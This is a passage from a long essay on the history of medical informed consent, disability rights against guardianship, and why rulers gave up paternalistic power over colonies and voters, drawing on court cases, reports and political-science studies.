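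Informed consent, as distinct from permission, entered American law in 1957 with the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo had cramps in his legs. Doctors looking for a blockage in his aorta injected the artery with a liquid that shows up on X-rays, and he woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. The doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. Justice Bray wrote that a doctor must not withhold facts a patient needs for "an intelligent consent". He then gave the doctor some discretion over what to say about risk, partly because full disclosure might frighten an apprehensive patient into refusing an operation that carried little danger. The court sent the case back for retrial, mainly because of other errors in the jury instructions. Bray gave hardly any reason for requiring consent, and Jay Katz, a psychiatrist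 who taught law at Yale, described the doctrine that began here as judges' "groping efforts".

Fifteen years later, in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit rejected the excuse that Bray had allowed. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain, had an operation on his spine in 1959. His surgeon, William Spence, did not mention the roughly one percent risk of paralysis, and told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and within hours could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. Spence testified that mentioning such a risk was bad practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed, and the worry might spoil the result.

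Judge Spottswood Robinson called it a "paternalistic notion" that a doctor could keep quiet about risks for fear that the patient would refuse treatment. He wrote that it was for the patient "to determine for himself the direction in which his interests seem to lie". Doctors had to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. Robinson reasoned from the patient's right to decide, but he did not apply it fully. To win damages, patients had to show that a prudent person would have refused the treatment, so someone with sincere but unusual reasons for refusing would lose.

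According to an encyclopedia entry on *The Belmont Report*, two research scandals brought in the federal government, the Tuskegee syphilis study and a series of hepatitis experiments on children with intellectual disabilities at Willowbrook, a state institution in New York. Congress set up a commission in 1974, and HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* reproduces what the commissioners published in 1979. They opened with the wartime experiments, but they based consent on "respect for persons" and made benefiting people a separate principle. Respect meant leaving autonomous people's actions alone unless these were "clearly detrimental to others", even if people would harm themselves. But the same principle entitled people with "diminished autonomy" to protection, if necessary by keeping them out of activities that might hurt them. The commissioners named mental disability as one possible cause of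 diminished autonomy, so they kept paternalism for many disabled adults while rejecting it for most adults.

The UK Supreme Court combined several arguments in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10 percent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not tell her about this risk. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left him with severe disabilities. McLellan testified that she routinely did not tell diabetic women about the risk because most would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed held that an adult of sound mind "is entitled to decide" which treatment to have. They also held that it was "manifestly untenable" for the law to assume patients could not understand medicine.

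Lady Hale suspected that McLellan's judgment was more moral than medical, and replied that a patient may rely on "her own values". She added that a woman who prized natural birth could likewise insist on it, whatever her doctors thought, and accept the danger to herself and her baby. The doctors may well be right about safety in that case, so Hale's argument does not depend on McLellan having been wrong. The court still let doctors withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, and nobody can force them to provide treatment they consider futile. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the same court added that professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable enough to mention.

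Salgo, Canterbury and Montgomery all involved a terrible injury, largely because a negligence claim requires harm. Robinson wrote that if a hidden risk never comes about, the doctor's silence, "however unpardonable", has no legal consequence. So a patient whose doctor kept her ignorant and cured her has no case in negligence, and these rulings cannot show how courts would treat successful paternalism. Battery, an older wrong, means touching someone without consent and does not require an injury. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against a doctor who had given an unconscious woman a blood transfusion after a car accident, although she was a Jehovah's Witness and carried a card refusing blood. The transfusion may well have saved her life, and the trial judge did not find the treatment negligent. This is about as close as a court gets to penalising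 successful paternalism, although Malette thought the transfusion a sin and would not have called it a success.

### Tuskegee and the ordinary silence of doctors

The Tuskegee study closely fits the bad-rule explanation. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it in Macon County, Alabama. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and gave them free meals, medical examinations and burial insurance. The study ended only after the Associated Press reported on it in 1972. The government settled a lawsuit for $10 million in 1974 and apologised in 1997.

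*Report on Charge I* (1973), by the government's Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel, gives details of how the study was run. During the Second World War, the army's draft board was ordering men with syphilis to get treatment, but it agreed to exempt 256 men in the study after receiving their names. In 1950 one of the study's doctors wrote that it had "contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives", and concluded that the staff owed it to the dead to make the study as good as possible. The researchers did not offer penicillin even after it became generally available, which the panel dated to 1953. By 1970 an official was admitting that nothing learned from the study would prevent, find or cure a single case of infectious syphilis.

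*The Tuskegee Timeline*, an older CDC page, gives a kinder account of the study's origin, saying it began in the hope of justifying treatment programmes for Black people. Even so, the men in the study were not the ones who stood to benefit, so this was hardly paternalism. People who claimed to be providing care exploited them, and an honest health service that offered treatment would have removed most of the grievance.

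Jay Katz, who sat on the panel that reviewed the Tuskegee syphilis study, approved its report with reservations. In an addendum, he argued that the most basic wrong was that the men were "never fairly consulted", rather than that they went untreated, since some of them might not have wanted treatment. The panel partly agreed. It judged the study unethical from the beginning because the men had not given informed consent, but allowed that a properly designed study before penicillin might have been justified with men who fully understood what they were joining.

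A doctor who told a dying patient that he would soon be up and about had nothing to gain. He meant to comfort the patient, and he often succeeded. The bad-rule explanation can still account for some of the objections to keeping patients uninformed. Patients who did not know that they were dying could not settle their affairs, and patients who did not know about an alternative could not ask for it. The 1847 code also told patients not to discuss their illness with a visiting doctor or send for a second one without their own doctor's consent, which protected incompetent doctors along with good ones. But these harms are fairly specific, and a bad-rule objection should have been met if doctors spoke up whenever silence would do harm. The judges in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* went further and held that the patient was entitled to the information whether or not it would improve her health. Their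 rulings show what lawyers came to think, but surveys are better evidence of what doctors and patients wanted.

### Consent as a safeguard for trust

Philosophers disagree about whether consent has much to do with patients running their own lives. Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that the point of consent procedures cannot be to secure autonomy, because they protect timid and conventional choices just as well as bold and reflective ones. She thinks they matter because they give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. In her earlier book *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), she set out to show that some conceptions of autonomy and trust are compatible and even support each other.

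O'Neill's view also changes what counts as good consent. Agreeing to one description of a procedure does not mean agreeing to everything that follows from it. At Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, some parents who had consented to the removal of "tissue" from their children objected when they learned that doctors had taken whole organs. O'Neill says their objection was logically sound, even though organs are made of tissue. Longer forms do not solve this, because no form can describe everything and long ones overwhelm people. She would instead give patients a limited amount of accurate information, easy ways to get more, and the right to change their minds where the treatment allows it. Being able to ask for more information lets patients check that they are not being deceived, and being able to withdraw lets them check that they are not being coerced.

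O'Neill's argument works against theories that treat autonomy as something many people never achieve. It has less force against authorship, which only concerns who makes the decision, because a timid patient who does what her mother would have done has still decided. O'Neill's own proposal gives patients "in effect a veto" over treatment, so she largely agrees with autonomy theorists that patients should decide, though for a different reason.

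Others defend informed consent as a way to preserve trust in medicine. Nir Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, reconstructs their argument from several writers, including O'Neill. They argue that people need to trust doctors in order to seek medical advice, follow it and take part in research. Deceiving or coercing patients endangers that trust, so doctors should obtain consent. Eyal finds the argument attractive at first. He points to African Americans' distrust of medicine, which is rooted in slavery and Tuskegee and is associated with fewer visits to doctors and less willingness to follow their advice.

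Eyal then argues that the argument from trust can't support consent as most people understand it. He imagines a patient who has refused a drug and is now asleep. A nurse could slip the drug into the drip, which would very probably improve the patient's life overall, and nobody outside the medical team would ever know. Public trust would be safe, yet most people think the nurse would be doing wrong. One reply is that such secrets occasionally come out and do enormous damage, so doctors should never take the chance. Eyal answers that a benevolent doctor, like a clever swindler, sometimes has good reason to expect to get away with it. He adds that some patients already trust doctors too much, and that disclosing risks and conflicts of interest can lower trust. He concludes that either the argument or the ordinary intuitions about consent need revision.

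### Consent as the patient's own decision

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the standard autonomy account in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They distinguished two senses of "informed consent". In the first, a signed form may count as consent because a hospital's rules say so. In the second, the one they cared about, a patient consents only if she intentionally authorises the treatment, with substantial understanding and without anyone else controlling her choice. Understanding a plan and going along with it doesn't amount to authorising it, because a patient can do both without ever being asked for her approval.

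Katz gives trust a larger role in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984). He thought doctors had never really talked with their patients about decisions, and that their silence hid how uncertain medicine was. Even a devoted doctor has wishes of their own and can't assume that the patient shares them. Katz wanted patients to trust their doctors, but only after honest conversation, and he wanted doctors to trust patients with the truth.

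These theories differ over a patient who refuses good treatment from a trusted doctor. Suppose she understands that an operation will probably lengthen her life, believes everything the surgeon has told her, and says no. Faden and Beauchamp would forbid the operation because she has not authorised it. Katz would want the surgeon to keep talking to her, and would let him override her only if she were in grave danger and her thinking were so impaired that conversation had broken down. O'Neill would forbid the operation as coercion. The argument from public trust rules it out only if people might find out.

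The High Court in London heard a case much like this in *Re C* (1994). A 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, had gangrene in his foot. A surgeon gave him about a 15 percent chance of surviving without an amputation below the knee. The man refused the amputation but accepted less drastic treatment. His delusions included a belief that he had been a great doctor, but the judge found that he understood the choice and forbade the hospital to amputate without his written consent. Nobody suggested that the surgeon was deceiving or exploiting him. He survived with the leg, so the decision looks better in hindsight than it did at the time.

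The public-trust argument is the weakest here, as Eyal expected. It is less clear whether O'Neill's position is an alternative to authorship. She believes there are good reasons not to coerce people but does not give them in her article. If it is wrong to coerce someone into something that is good for her, her refusal must matter apart from her welfare, and that sounds very like authorship. O'Neill is a Kantian, though, and could answer that coercion is wrong because nobody could make it a principle for everyone to act on, not because choosing is valuable. On that view patients may refuse treatment, but it does not follow that they want to make the decision themselves. Both *Montgomery* and O'Neill allow a patient to say she would rather not hear the details.

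### Residents of a good home

Disabled people in institutions had less power than patients, and for longer. Leonard Cheshire, a celebrated British bomber pilot, opened Le Court in Hampshire in 1948 as the first of his charity's homes. Paul Hunt, who had muscular dystrophy, moved there in 1956 as a young man. Some of the staff were devoted, but he and other residents were soon fighting the management over bedtimes, alcohol, relationships and whether residents would have any say in running the home.

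The residents asked for outside researchers, and Eric Miller and Geraldine Gwynne of the Tavistock Institute in London took up the work. In *A Life Apart* (1972) they wrote that society had in effect declared the residents of such institutions socially dead, and they recommended ways to make institutional life more humane. Hunt was furious. In a later essay he called them "parasite people" who had sided with the residents' oppressors while claiming to be balanced, because they assumed that severely disabled people would go on living in institutions. If he had objected only to bad rules, he should have welcomed their suggestions as at least a beginning.

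In September 1972 Hunt wrote to the *Guardian* to propose an organisation of residents. He complained of institutions where "their views are ignored" and of "authoritarian and often cruel regimes", so he objected to bad treatment as well as powerlessness. The letter led to the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, or UPIAS, which gave full membership only to disabled people. Its policy statement acknowledged that some staff in institutions did their best, but held that the function of a segregated institution defeated their efforts.

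UPIAS explained its aims most clearly in *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), which records a dispute with the Disability Alliance, a group of charities and academics that campaigned for a state disability income. UPIAS members objected that experts would assess disabled people for this income, and that other experts were asking for it on their behalf. They argued that "it is society which disables physically impaired people", by excluding them from ordinary life. They wanted disabled people to take control of their own lives, "with the advice and help of others", and professionals to commit to promoting that control. They were asking for both standing in society and authorship of their lives.

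American activists made the same distinction. Ed Roberts, who was paralysed from the neck down by polio, started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1962 and had to live in the campus hospital. He and other disabled students helped found the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley in 1972. They defined independence as deciding how to live, not as dressing or washing without help, and wanted to hire, instruct and dismiss their own assistants. A group at Le Court later persuaded Hampshire to give them the money it was spending on their places in the home, so that they could pay for help in homes of their own. Trials of personal budgets have since tested what happens when people control the money spent on their care.

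The competence explanation fits much of this history. Hunt and Roberts may have needed help to lift a cup, but their judgment was sound, and the institutions treated physical dependence as if it were mental incapacity. Someone whose disability does affect their judgment is a harder case.

### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske, an American chaplain who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, took up that case in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972). He had seen Scandinavian services let people take ordinary risks, at work and in the street, that American institutions would have protected them from. He argued that overprotection looks kind but smothers people, and that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

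Perske accepted that some of the people he worked with would get hurt, and thought that a life without risk was worse. He did not claim that they judged danger better than the staff did, so his argument goes beyond the competence explanation. But it does not necessarily extend to authorship, because he also thought that people learn from taking risks and find more in life. A well-informed guardian who cared about those benefits could allow the right amount of risk, and the person would have a richer life without having decided anything.

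### Article 12 and the end of guardianship

Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have equal legal capacity in "all aspects of life", and it requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity means the power to hold rights and to make decisions that others must recognise, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation.

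Suppose a woman with Down's syndrome wants to leave her parents' house for a flat. Under full guardianship, her guardian decides, usually according to her best interests. A good guardian will ask what she wants, but if the guardian says no, she doesn't move. Under supported decision-making, she chooses people she trusts to help her. They might visit flats with her, explain the lease in plain words and help her talk to the landlord. They can tell her the flat is a mistake, but she signs the lease, and if she disagrees with them, her decision stands.

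Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down's syndrome in Virginia, wanted to live with two friends who employed her in their shop, but her mother and stepfather sought guardianship and wanted her in a group home. In 2013 a judge sent her to live with the friends. He made them her guardians for only a year and told them to help her learn to make her own decisions. The ruling was a compromise, since it still placed her under guardianship.

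In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention published General Comment No. 1, its interpretation of Article 12. The comment distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, which vary from person to person. The committee wrote that "perceived or actual deficits in mental capacity" must not justify taking away legal capacity, even for a single decision, so it called on states to replace guardianship entirely and end compulsory psychiatric treatment. This is direct evidence against the competence explanation, because the committee rejected paternalism while accepting that some of the incapacity was real. It is weaker evidence of what disabled people in general wanted, because although their organisations had a large part in drafting the convention, people with the most severe cognitive disabilities could not easily take part.

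Some people can't form or express a decision, however much help they get. Someone in a coma cannot choose a treatment, and someone with very advanced dementia may not be able to follow the question. For such cases, the committee said that, after real efforts to find out what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of her best interests. They would look at what she has said and done, what she enjoys and how she reacts. Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner had made a similar proposal to the Law Commission of Ontario in 2010. Under their proposal, a facilitator could make decisions for someone if even her supporters could not understand her well enough to act on her wishes.

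Critics reply that this is still substitute decision-making. That is partly unfair, because the two standards can give different answers. A guardian deciding by best interests might approve a transfusion for an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, while someone interpreting her will would not. But the committee's answer works only where there is a will to interpret. For someone with a profound disability from birth who shows little beyond comfort and distress, an interpreter has almost nothing to go on except what seems good for her.

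A different problem arises when a person's wishes are clear but appear to come from an illness. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's position would endanger the health and even the lives of people in severe mental crises, who might regain control of their lives with treatment. Defenders of the committee point out that the law lets other people make disastrous decisions, and that a person can say in advance how she wants to be treated in a crisis. The second reply works for people who have been ill before and planned ahead, but not for people in a first episode.

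In 2016, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a woman with a severe psychiatric illness who had refused treatment for breast cancer. German law allowed compulsory treatment only during confinement, and a court could not lawfully confine her because she was too weak to leave. The judges held that the state must allow compulsory treatment in such cases because it has a duty to protect people who cannot form a free will. They also held that the UN committee's view did not bind them.

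### The law in 2026

Governments have moved in both directions since then. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults, and Spain followed in 2021. Ireland began to wind up wardship in 2023. All four still let a court appoint someone when a person cannot make her wishes known. Canada and Australia had already declared, when they ratified the convention, that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, although many states now recognise supported decision-making agreements, starting with Texas in 2015.

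Compulsory treatment has expanded in parts of North America, mostly in response to homelessness and addiction. In 2023 California widened its definition of "gravely disabled" to include people with severe addictions and people who cannot keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care, and every county had to apply the new definition by January 2026. New York changed its law in 2025 to make it easier to commit people who cannot meet their own basic needs. The same year, the Canadian province of Alberta passed a law that lets a commission order treatment for addiction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to encourage the commitment of mentally ill people who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves.

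Supporters of these measures often use openly paternalistic language, and many are probably sincere. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, spoke in 2022 of a "moral obligation" to help people who were too ill to know they needed treatment. But Trump's order is titled *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, and residents who want an encampment gone may not be trying to help the people in it. The new laws are therefore mixed evidence that voters have become more willing to overrule people for their own good.

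England and Wales have gone the other way, at least in law. The Mental Health Act 2025 raises the level of harm that justifies detention and gives more weight to wishes that patients have stated in advance. It will also stop hospitals from detaining people for long-term treatment merely because they are autistic or have a learning disability. The government expects to take about ten years to bring the whole Act into force.

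Germany's Constitutional Court ruled again in November 2024, in the case of a woman with schizophrenia whose custodian wanted her to receive compulsory medication where she lived. The law required that it be given in a hospital, and staff sometimes had to restrain her to take her there, which she found traumatic. The judges held that this requirement was unconstitutional when moving the patient would harm her and treatment at home would be nearly as safe, and they gave parliament until the end of 2026 to change it. They were trying to make compulsion less cruel for her, but she cannot refuse the medication under either version of the rule.

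## Why those in power gave way

People had demanded better treatment and a say in their own affairs for centuries, and rulers had mostly ignored them. So the demands alone can't explain why paternalistic arrangements ended when they did. Their decline is evidence about where moral reflection leads only if they ended at least partly because people thought harder about them and found them wrong, and not just because the rulers were broke, frightened or careless.

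The moral reflection that led rulers to give way may have been their subjects' rather than their own. For example, a minister might give up a colony because its people will no longer obey. They may have changed their minds about empire even if he hasn't.

### Arguments and costs at the end of empire

The political scientist Neta Crawford (2002) makes the most thorough case for moral argument. In *Argument and Change in World Politics*, she argues that ethical arguments explain decolonization better than economics or power politics do. Seventy territories left colonial rule between 1945 and 1979, but she thinks critics of empire had laid the foundations between 1750 and the 1930s. They began by attacking particular practices, first slavery and then forced labour. As those became shameful, defenders of empire had to show that it benefited its subjects, and the League of Nations made some colonial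 powers report on whether it did. On this account, paternalism helped to undo itself, because anyone who accepts that a ruler has a duty to benefit its subjects can ask whether the ruler has met it, and before long whether the ruler should rule at all.

Moral arguments that had been available for two centuries can't by themselves explain why empires collapsed in three decades. European powers took most of Africa after 1880, when abolitionists had already won their argument against slavery, and some of those powers justified the conquests as a way to end the slave trade.

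It also matters which arguments won. Crawford separates ethical arguments, about what it is right to do, from practical ones, about what works, and identity arguments, about what people like us do. Her example of an identity argument is a French deputy's declaration in 1930 that "France will be a great colonizing power, or it will cease to be France". Charles de Gaulle publicly dropped that idea in April 1961, but he gave a practical reason, that decolonization was in France's interest and was therefore its policy. An argument had persuaded him, but probably not the argument that Algerians had a right to govern themselves. In Crawford's theory, arguments often succeed because they use a vivid analogy or appeal to fear or shame. So even if argument ended colonial rule, people may not have reasoned well about it.

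Robert Jackson, in *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization*, also credits a change of norms. His best evidence is that after 1945 other governments recognised many new states as sovereign equals even though those states could barely police their territory or pay their officials, and continued to recognise them when they failed. In earlier centuries stronger neighbours would have taken them over. Jackson's account explains why weakness stopped being a reason to withhold independence. It explains less well why any particular government left when it did. A government can also follow a new norm because it fears condemnation, without believing in it.

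Economic theories explain decolonization by the changing balance of costs and returns. New weapons and ships once let a few Europeans conquer large territories cheaply. Then rising wages made soldiers expensive, and the weapons spread to the people they had been used against. Meanwhile, rich economies depended less on seizing land and minerals, which they could buy. Once conquest was no longer profitable, every great power lost interest in it at about the same time, which explains why none rushed to take over the colonies that Britain and France gave up. War sped this up. Britain ended the Second World War deep in debt, and the Netherlands gave up Indonesia in 1949 after two military campaigns and an American threat to cut off aid.

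But the costs and benefits were less clear to the officials who calculated them. In January 1957 Harold Macmillan, the new British prime minister, asked for "something like a profit and loss account" for each colony. His officials reported that the economic arguments for staying and for leaving were about evenly balanced. His request is good evidence that cost mattered to him, but their answer can't have settled the policy.

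The larger problem is that the difficulty of holding a colony depends on what the ruler is willing to do. Lothar von Trotha, who commanded the German forces that massacred the Herero in 1904, boasted of "shedding rivers of blood and money". British and French forces still used torture and detention camps in the 1950s, but their governments tried to hide it because exposure now did them political damage at home. In 1959 guards at Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death, and the killings caused an uproar in Parliament. So empire became harder to sustain partly because moral disapproval had political consequences, and partly because colonized people had concluded they should no longer obey.

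Reus-Smit, in *Protean power and revolutions in rights*, argues that local rebellions alone cannot explain why several empires fell almost together, since the rebellions varied greatly in strength. He attributes the collapse to a revolution in ideas about rights. *UN Resolution 1514*, a history of the 1960 declaration on colonialism, describes part of how this happened. People from the postcolonial world helped to shape the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then used it to argue that colonial rule must end. A defender of the economic account can reply that the parts of an empire depended on one another. India had supplied Britain with a large army at Indian taxpayers' expense, and once India left, bases and garrisons elsewhere were worth less and cost more.

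Iain Macleod later admitted that as colonial secretary he had deliberately sped up Britain's withdrawal from much of Africa. He said that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed, and that Britain could not have held its African territories by force. Both reasons probably influenced him, and there is no way to determine how much each contributed to the decision.

### The vote as a binding promise

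Economists have a well-developed theory of why elites share power, and it doesn't require anyone's moral views to change. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set it out in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their account, the poor outnumber the rich and want some of their money, but can seldom organise. Sometimes a crisis lets them threaten revolution. The rich can then offer higher wages or cheap bread, but the poor know the offer will lapse once the crisis passes.

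A simplified version of the model shows when this matters. Let y be a poor person's yearly income, T the most the rich can transfer to that person in a year, and R the yearly value of revolution after all the destruction it causes. The threat recurs in any year with probability q, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to next year relative to this one. If the rich pay only when threatened, their offer is worth y + T(1 − β(1 − q)) a year on average. If the poor have the vote they can collect T every year, so democracy is worth y + T. The rich therefore extend the vote when

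y + T(1 − β(1 − q)) < R ≤ y + T,

as long as repression would cost them more than democracy.

Suppose that y is 10, T is 5, R is 13 and β is 0.9. If the threat arises one year in ten, the temporary offer is worth 10.95, and the poor would rather revolt. The vote is worth 15, so it prevents a revolt. If the threat arises nine years in ten, the temporary offer is worth 14.55 and no vote is needed. A rare threat is more likely to bring democracy than a constant one, because people who can always threaten revolt can keep winning concessions without the vote.

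In this model the poor care about income, and the vote is just a way to make the rich keep their promises. If a ruler could commit himself to paying the poor, he would have nothing to fear from them. The model leaves out any moral reflection by the elite and any wish among the people to govern themselves. If it fully explained the spread of the vote, that history would give hardly any support to the argument about AI.

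The claim that governments reform to head off revolution is hard to test, because nobody can observe how threatened a government felt, and unrest and reform affect each other. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) get round this by studying revolutions in neighbouring countries, which should alarm a government whether or not its own people are restless. In two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, they find robust evidence that such revolutions made franchise extensions more likely, and some evidence that war did too. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues add evidence from Africa and from Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, and conclude that credible threats of revolution have systematically led to pre-emptive reform.

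This is good evidence that fear mattered, but weaker evidence that ideas didn't, because news of a revolution spreads both. When Parisians overthrew King Louis-Philippe in 1848, ministers elsewhere learned that a king could be overthrown, while their subjects also learned that Frenchmen thought every man should vote. The evidence from Britain in 1832 also looks mixed. Aidt and Franck, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, studied how members of Parliament voted on the Reform Act and found that the Act had some popular support as well.

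### Reform that paid the elite

Elites may also have widened the vote because they gained from it, as Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). Suppose a town taxes each of its 1,000 rich voters £10, enough to build a water supply worth £15 to each resident. A candidate can beat that plan by promising to split the money among a bare majority, who would get almost £20 each. The rich as a group would then get back only what they paid in. If another 9,000 people who are too poor to tax also get the vote, the same money comes to only about £2 for each member of a majority. The candidate who offers clean water then wins, and the average rich voter is £5 better off than before. They had in mind nineteenth-century Britain, where towns began to spend heavily on sanitation.

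Few reforms seem to have followed this logic. Midhat Pasha, an Ottoman reformer, did complain in 1875 that governors were buying their posts and ruining the provinces, and he wanted ministers to answer to an elected assembly. He got a constitution the next year, but the sultan banished him and suspended it the year after.

### Rulers who blundered

The political scientist Daniel Treisman doubts that most rulers chose democracy at all. For *Democracy by mistake* (2020), he collected the 316 cases since 1800 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization, then dropped 46 that matched no real reform. He wrote a synopsis of each of the remaining 270 from histories, memoirs, diaries and newspapers, more than 2,300 pages in all. He rated, on a five-point scale, how well the evidence fitted each of five theories of deliberate reform and whether any of ten kinds of mistake had contributed.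 He counted a theory or a mistake only if he judged that it "probably" or "very probably" applied.

By a mistake he means a choice that left the ruler with worse prospects than some other feasible choice, even if the ruler reasoned well from bad information. Augusto Pinochet called a plebiscite in Chile in 1988, sure that he would win, and lost. Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falklands because he thought a British military response "absolutely improbable". On average across the eight definitions, mistakes contributed to 74 percent of democratizations. Another 23 percent were deliberate, and in 3 percent the ruler fell without having made any clear mistake. The five theories of deliberate reform did poorly:

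| Why rulers might choose reform | Average share of cases that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To promise redistribution and prevent revolution | 5% | South Africa, 1994 |
| To win new voters for the ruling party | 5% | Britain, 1884 |
| To get citizens to fight | 5% | Italy, 1912 |
| To replace patronage with public goods | 2% | Ottoman Empire, 1876 |
| To settle a long deadlock between factions | 16% | Venezuela, 1958 |
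| At least one of these | 29% | |

The low figure for redistribution is compatible with Aidt and Jensen's result, because Treisman also finds popular unrest before at least three-quarters of democratizations. He rarely finds the rest of Acemoglu and Robinson's story. Often the crowd overthrew the ruler and someone else brought in democracy, or the quarrel had nothing to do with money. Poland's Communists even hoped that sharing power would help them impose painful price rises. So fear of revolution may well make reform more likely even when the vote is not a promise to redistribute.

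There are two reasons to be cautious about the 74 percent figure. First, Treisman studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so he can't say how often autocrats made the same mistakes and stayed in power, and he makes no general causal claim. Second, his definition of a mistake is broad. Almost any ruler who has lost power could have done something better, and historians who know the outcome will tend to notice it. An assistant independently coded 14 of the cases and also attributed 12 of them to mistakes, but the assistant used the same sources.

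Even if the figure is right, moral reflection could have played a large part among citizens, though not much of one among rulers. A mistake explains why a ruler lost control, but not why democracy followed instead of another dictator. Many of the mistakes were also misjudgments of what people believed. Badly handled elections and referendums contributed to 22 percent of cases, and violence that provoked more opposition also contributed to 22 percent, with some overlap. In Bangladesh in 1990, the shooting of several students and a professor set off nationwide demonstrations that brought down the president. In Chile, Pinochet held a referendum on his rule when most voters had already decided against him.

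None of Treisman's five theories involves a ruler deciding that his own rule was unjust. Two-thirds of the cases he classes as deliberate fit none of the five, and the other reasons he mentions include foreign occupation and international pressure. A few rulers may have reached that conclusion in these cases, or in the 7 to 12 percent of cases in which insiders promoted someone who turned out to be a reformer, but the evidence gives no reason to think that many did.

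Treisman left votes for women out of his definitions because the causes were probably different. In most countries women were in no position to threaten revolution, and men had to vote to admit them. The clearest example is Switzerland, where men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in a national referendum in 1959 and accepted it by about two to one in 1971. No regime had fallen in the meantime, and there was no threat of revolt. The government was embarrassed that it could not fully sign the European Convention on Human Rights, and some older voters had died, but such a large swing among the people who held power looks a lot like a change of mind. Elsewhere parties were more calculating. Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians tended to give women the vote when they needed new supporters and expected to find them among women.

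### Lawsuits, scandals and hospital budgets

American hospitals had a selfish reason to ask for consent, since a signed form was inexpensive protection against a lawsuit. That motive explains why hospitals used the forms better than it explains why the law required consent. Before patients could sue over undisclosed risks, judges had to decide that failing to disclose them was a wrong, and the medical profession resisted. During the malpractice crisis of the mid-1970s, many states passed statutes on informed consent, often to make such suits harder to win.

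Scandals explain the timing of the rules on research. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, published a list of 22 studies that he considered unethical, and Congress acted after newspapers reported on the Tuskegee study in 1972. But the Tuskegee researchers had been publishing their results in medical journals since 1936, and few of the doctors who read them objected. The facts led to new rules only after they reached people who were shocked by them. It is hard to say whether the public would have been shocked in 1936, because nobody told them about the study.

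Psychiatric hospitals emptied mainly because of money. American state and county hospitals held about 559,000 patients in 1955. From 1965 Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor, would not pay for most adults under 65 in mental hospitals but would help to pay for nursing homes, so states moved patients out to save money. Many of them went to nursing homes, where other people still made their decisions.

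Institutions for people with intellectual disabilities make a useful comparison, because states had a financial reason to keep residents in them. From 1971, Medicaid would pay for care in institutions that met certain standards. Yet the number of residents, which had peaked at about 195,000 in 1967, kept falling. Parents' campaigns, lawsuits and exposés are a more plausible cause than savings, although the standards also gave states a reason to reduce crowding.

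Here too, cost depended on what people would tolerate. Large institutions were cheap because they neglected their residents. In 1971 a federal judge ruled that patients committed to an Alabama hospital had a constitutional right to treatment, and the next year he set minimum staffing levels. Once courts required decent care, large institutions were no longer cheap. Someone could then recommend closing one on cost alone, without any view about who should decide where its residents lived.

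### Injustice as a cause of its own end

The philosopher Joshua Cohen connects these unsentimental causes with morality. In *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997), he argues that the injustice of slavery helped to end it. Slaves had basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Slavery was unjust because it violated those interests, so nobody could expect slaves to agree to it freely. For the same reason, slaves resisted by running away, working slowly, breaking tools and sometimes rebelling. In the American Civil War, many escaped and fought for the Union. Masters had to spend heavily on force, which made slavery more fragile than a system that respected those interests would have been. The injustice also helped abolitionists, because they could truthfully argue that slavery was wrong.

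An obvious objection is that the injustice of slavery adds nothing to the explanation, since the slaves' interests explain their resistance and their resistance explains the system's weakness. Cohen replies that the features that made slavery unjust also made it unstable, so calling it unjust identifies a real pattern. This reply is reasonable, though limited. If he is right, a ruler who yields to unrest or rising costs may be responding to injustice without having thought about it. Examples would include colonial officials who found they could no longer afford to govern, and autocrats who fired on crowds until unrest forced them to yield.

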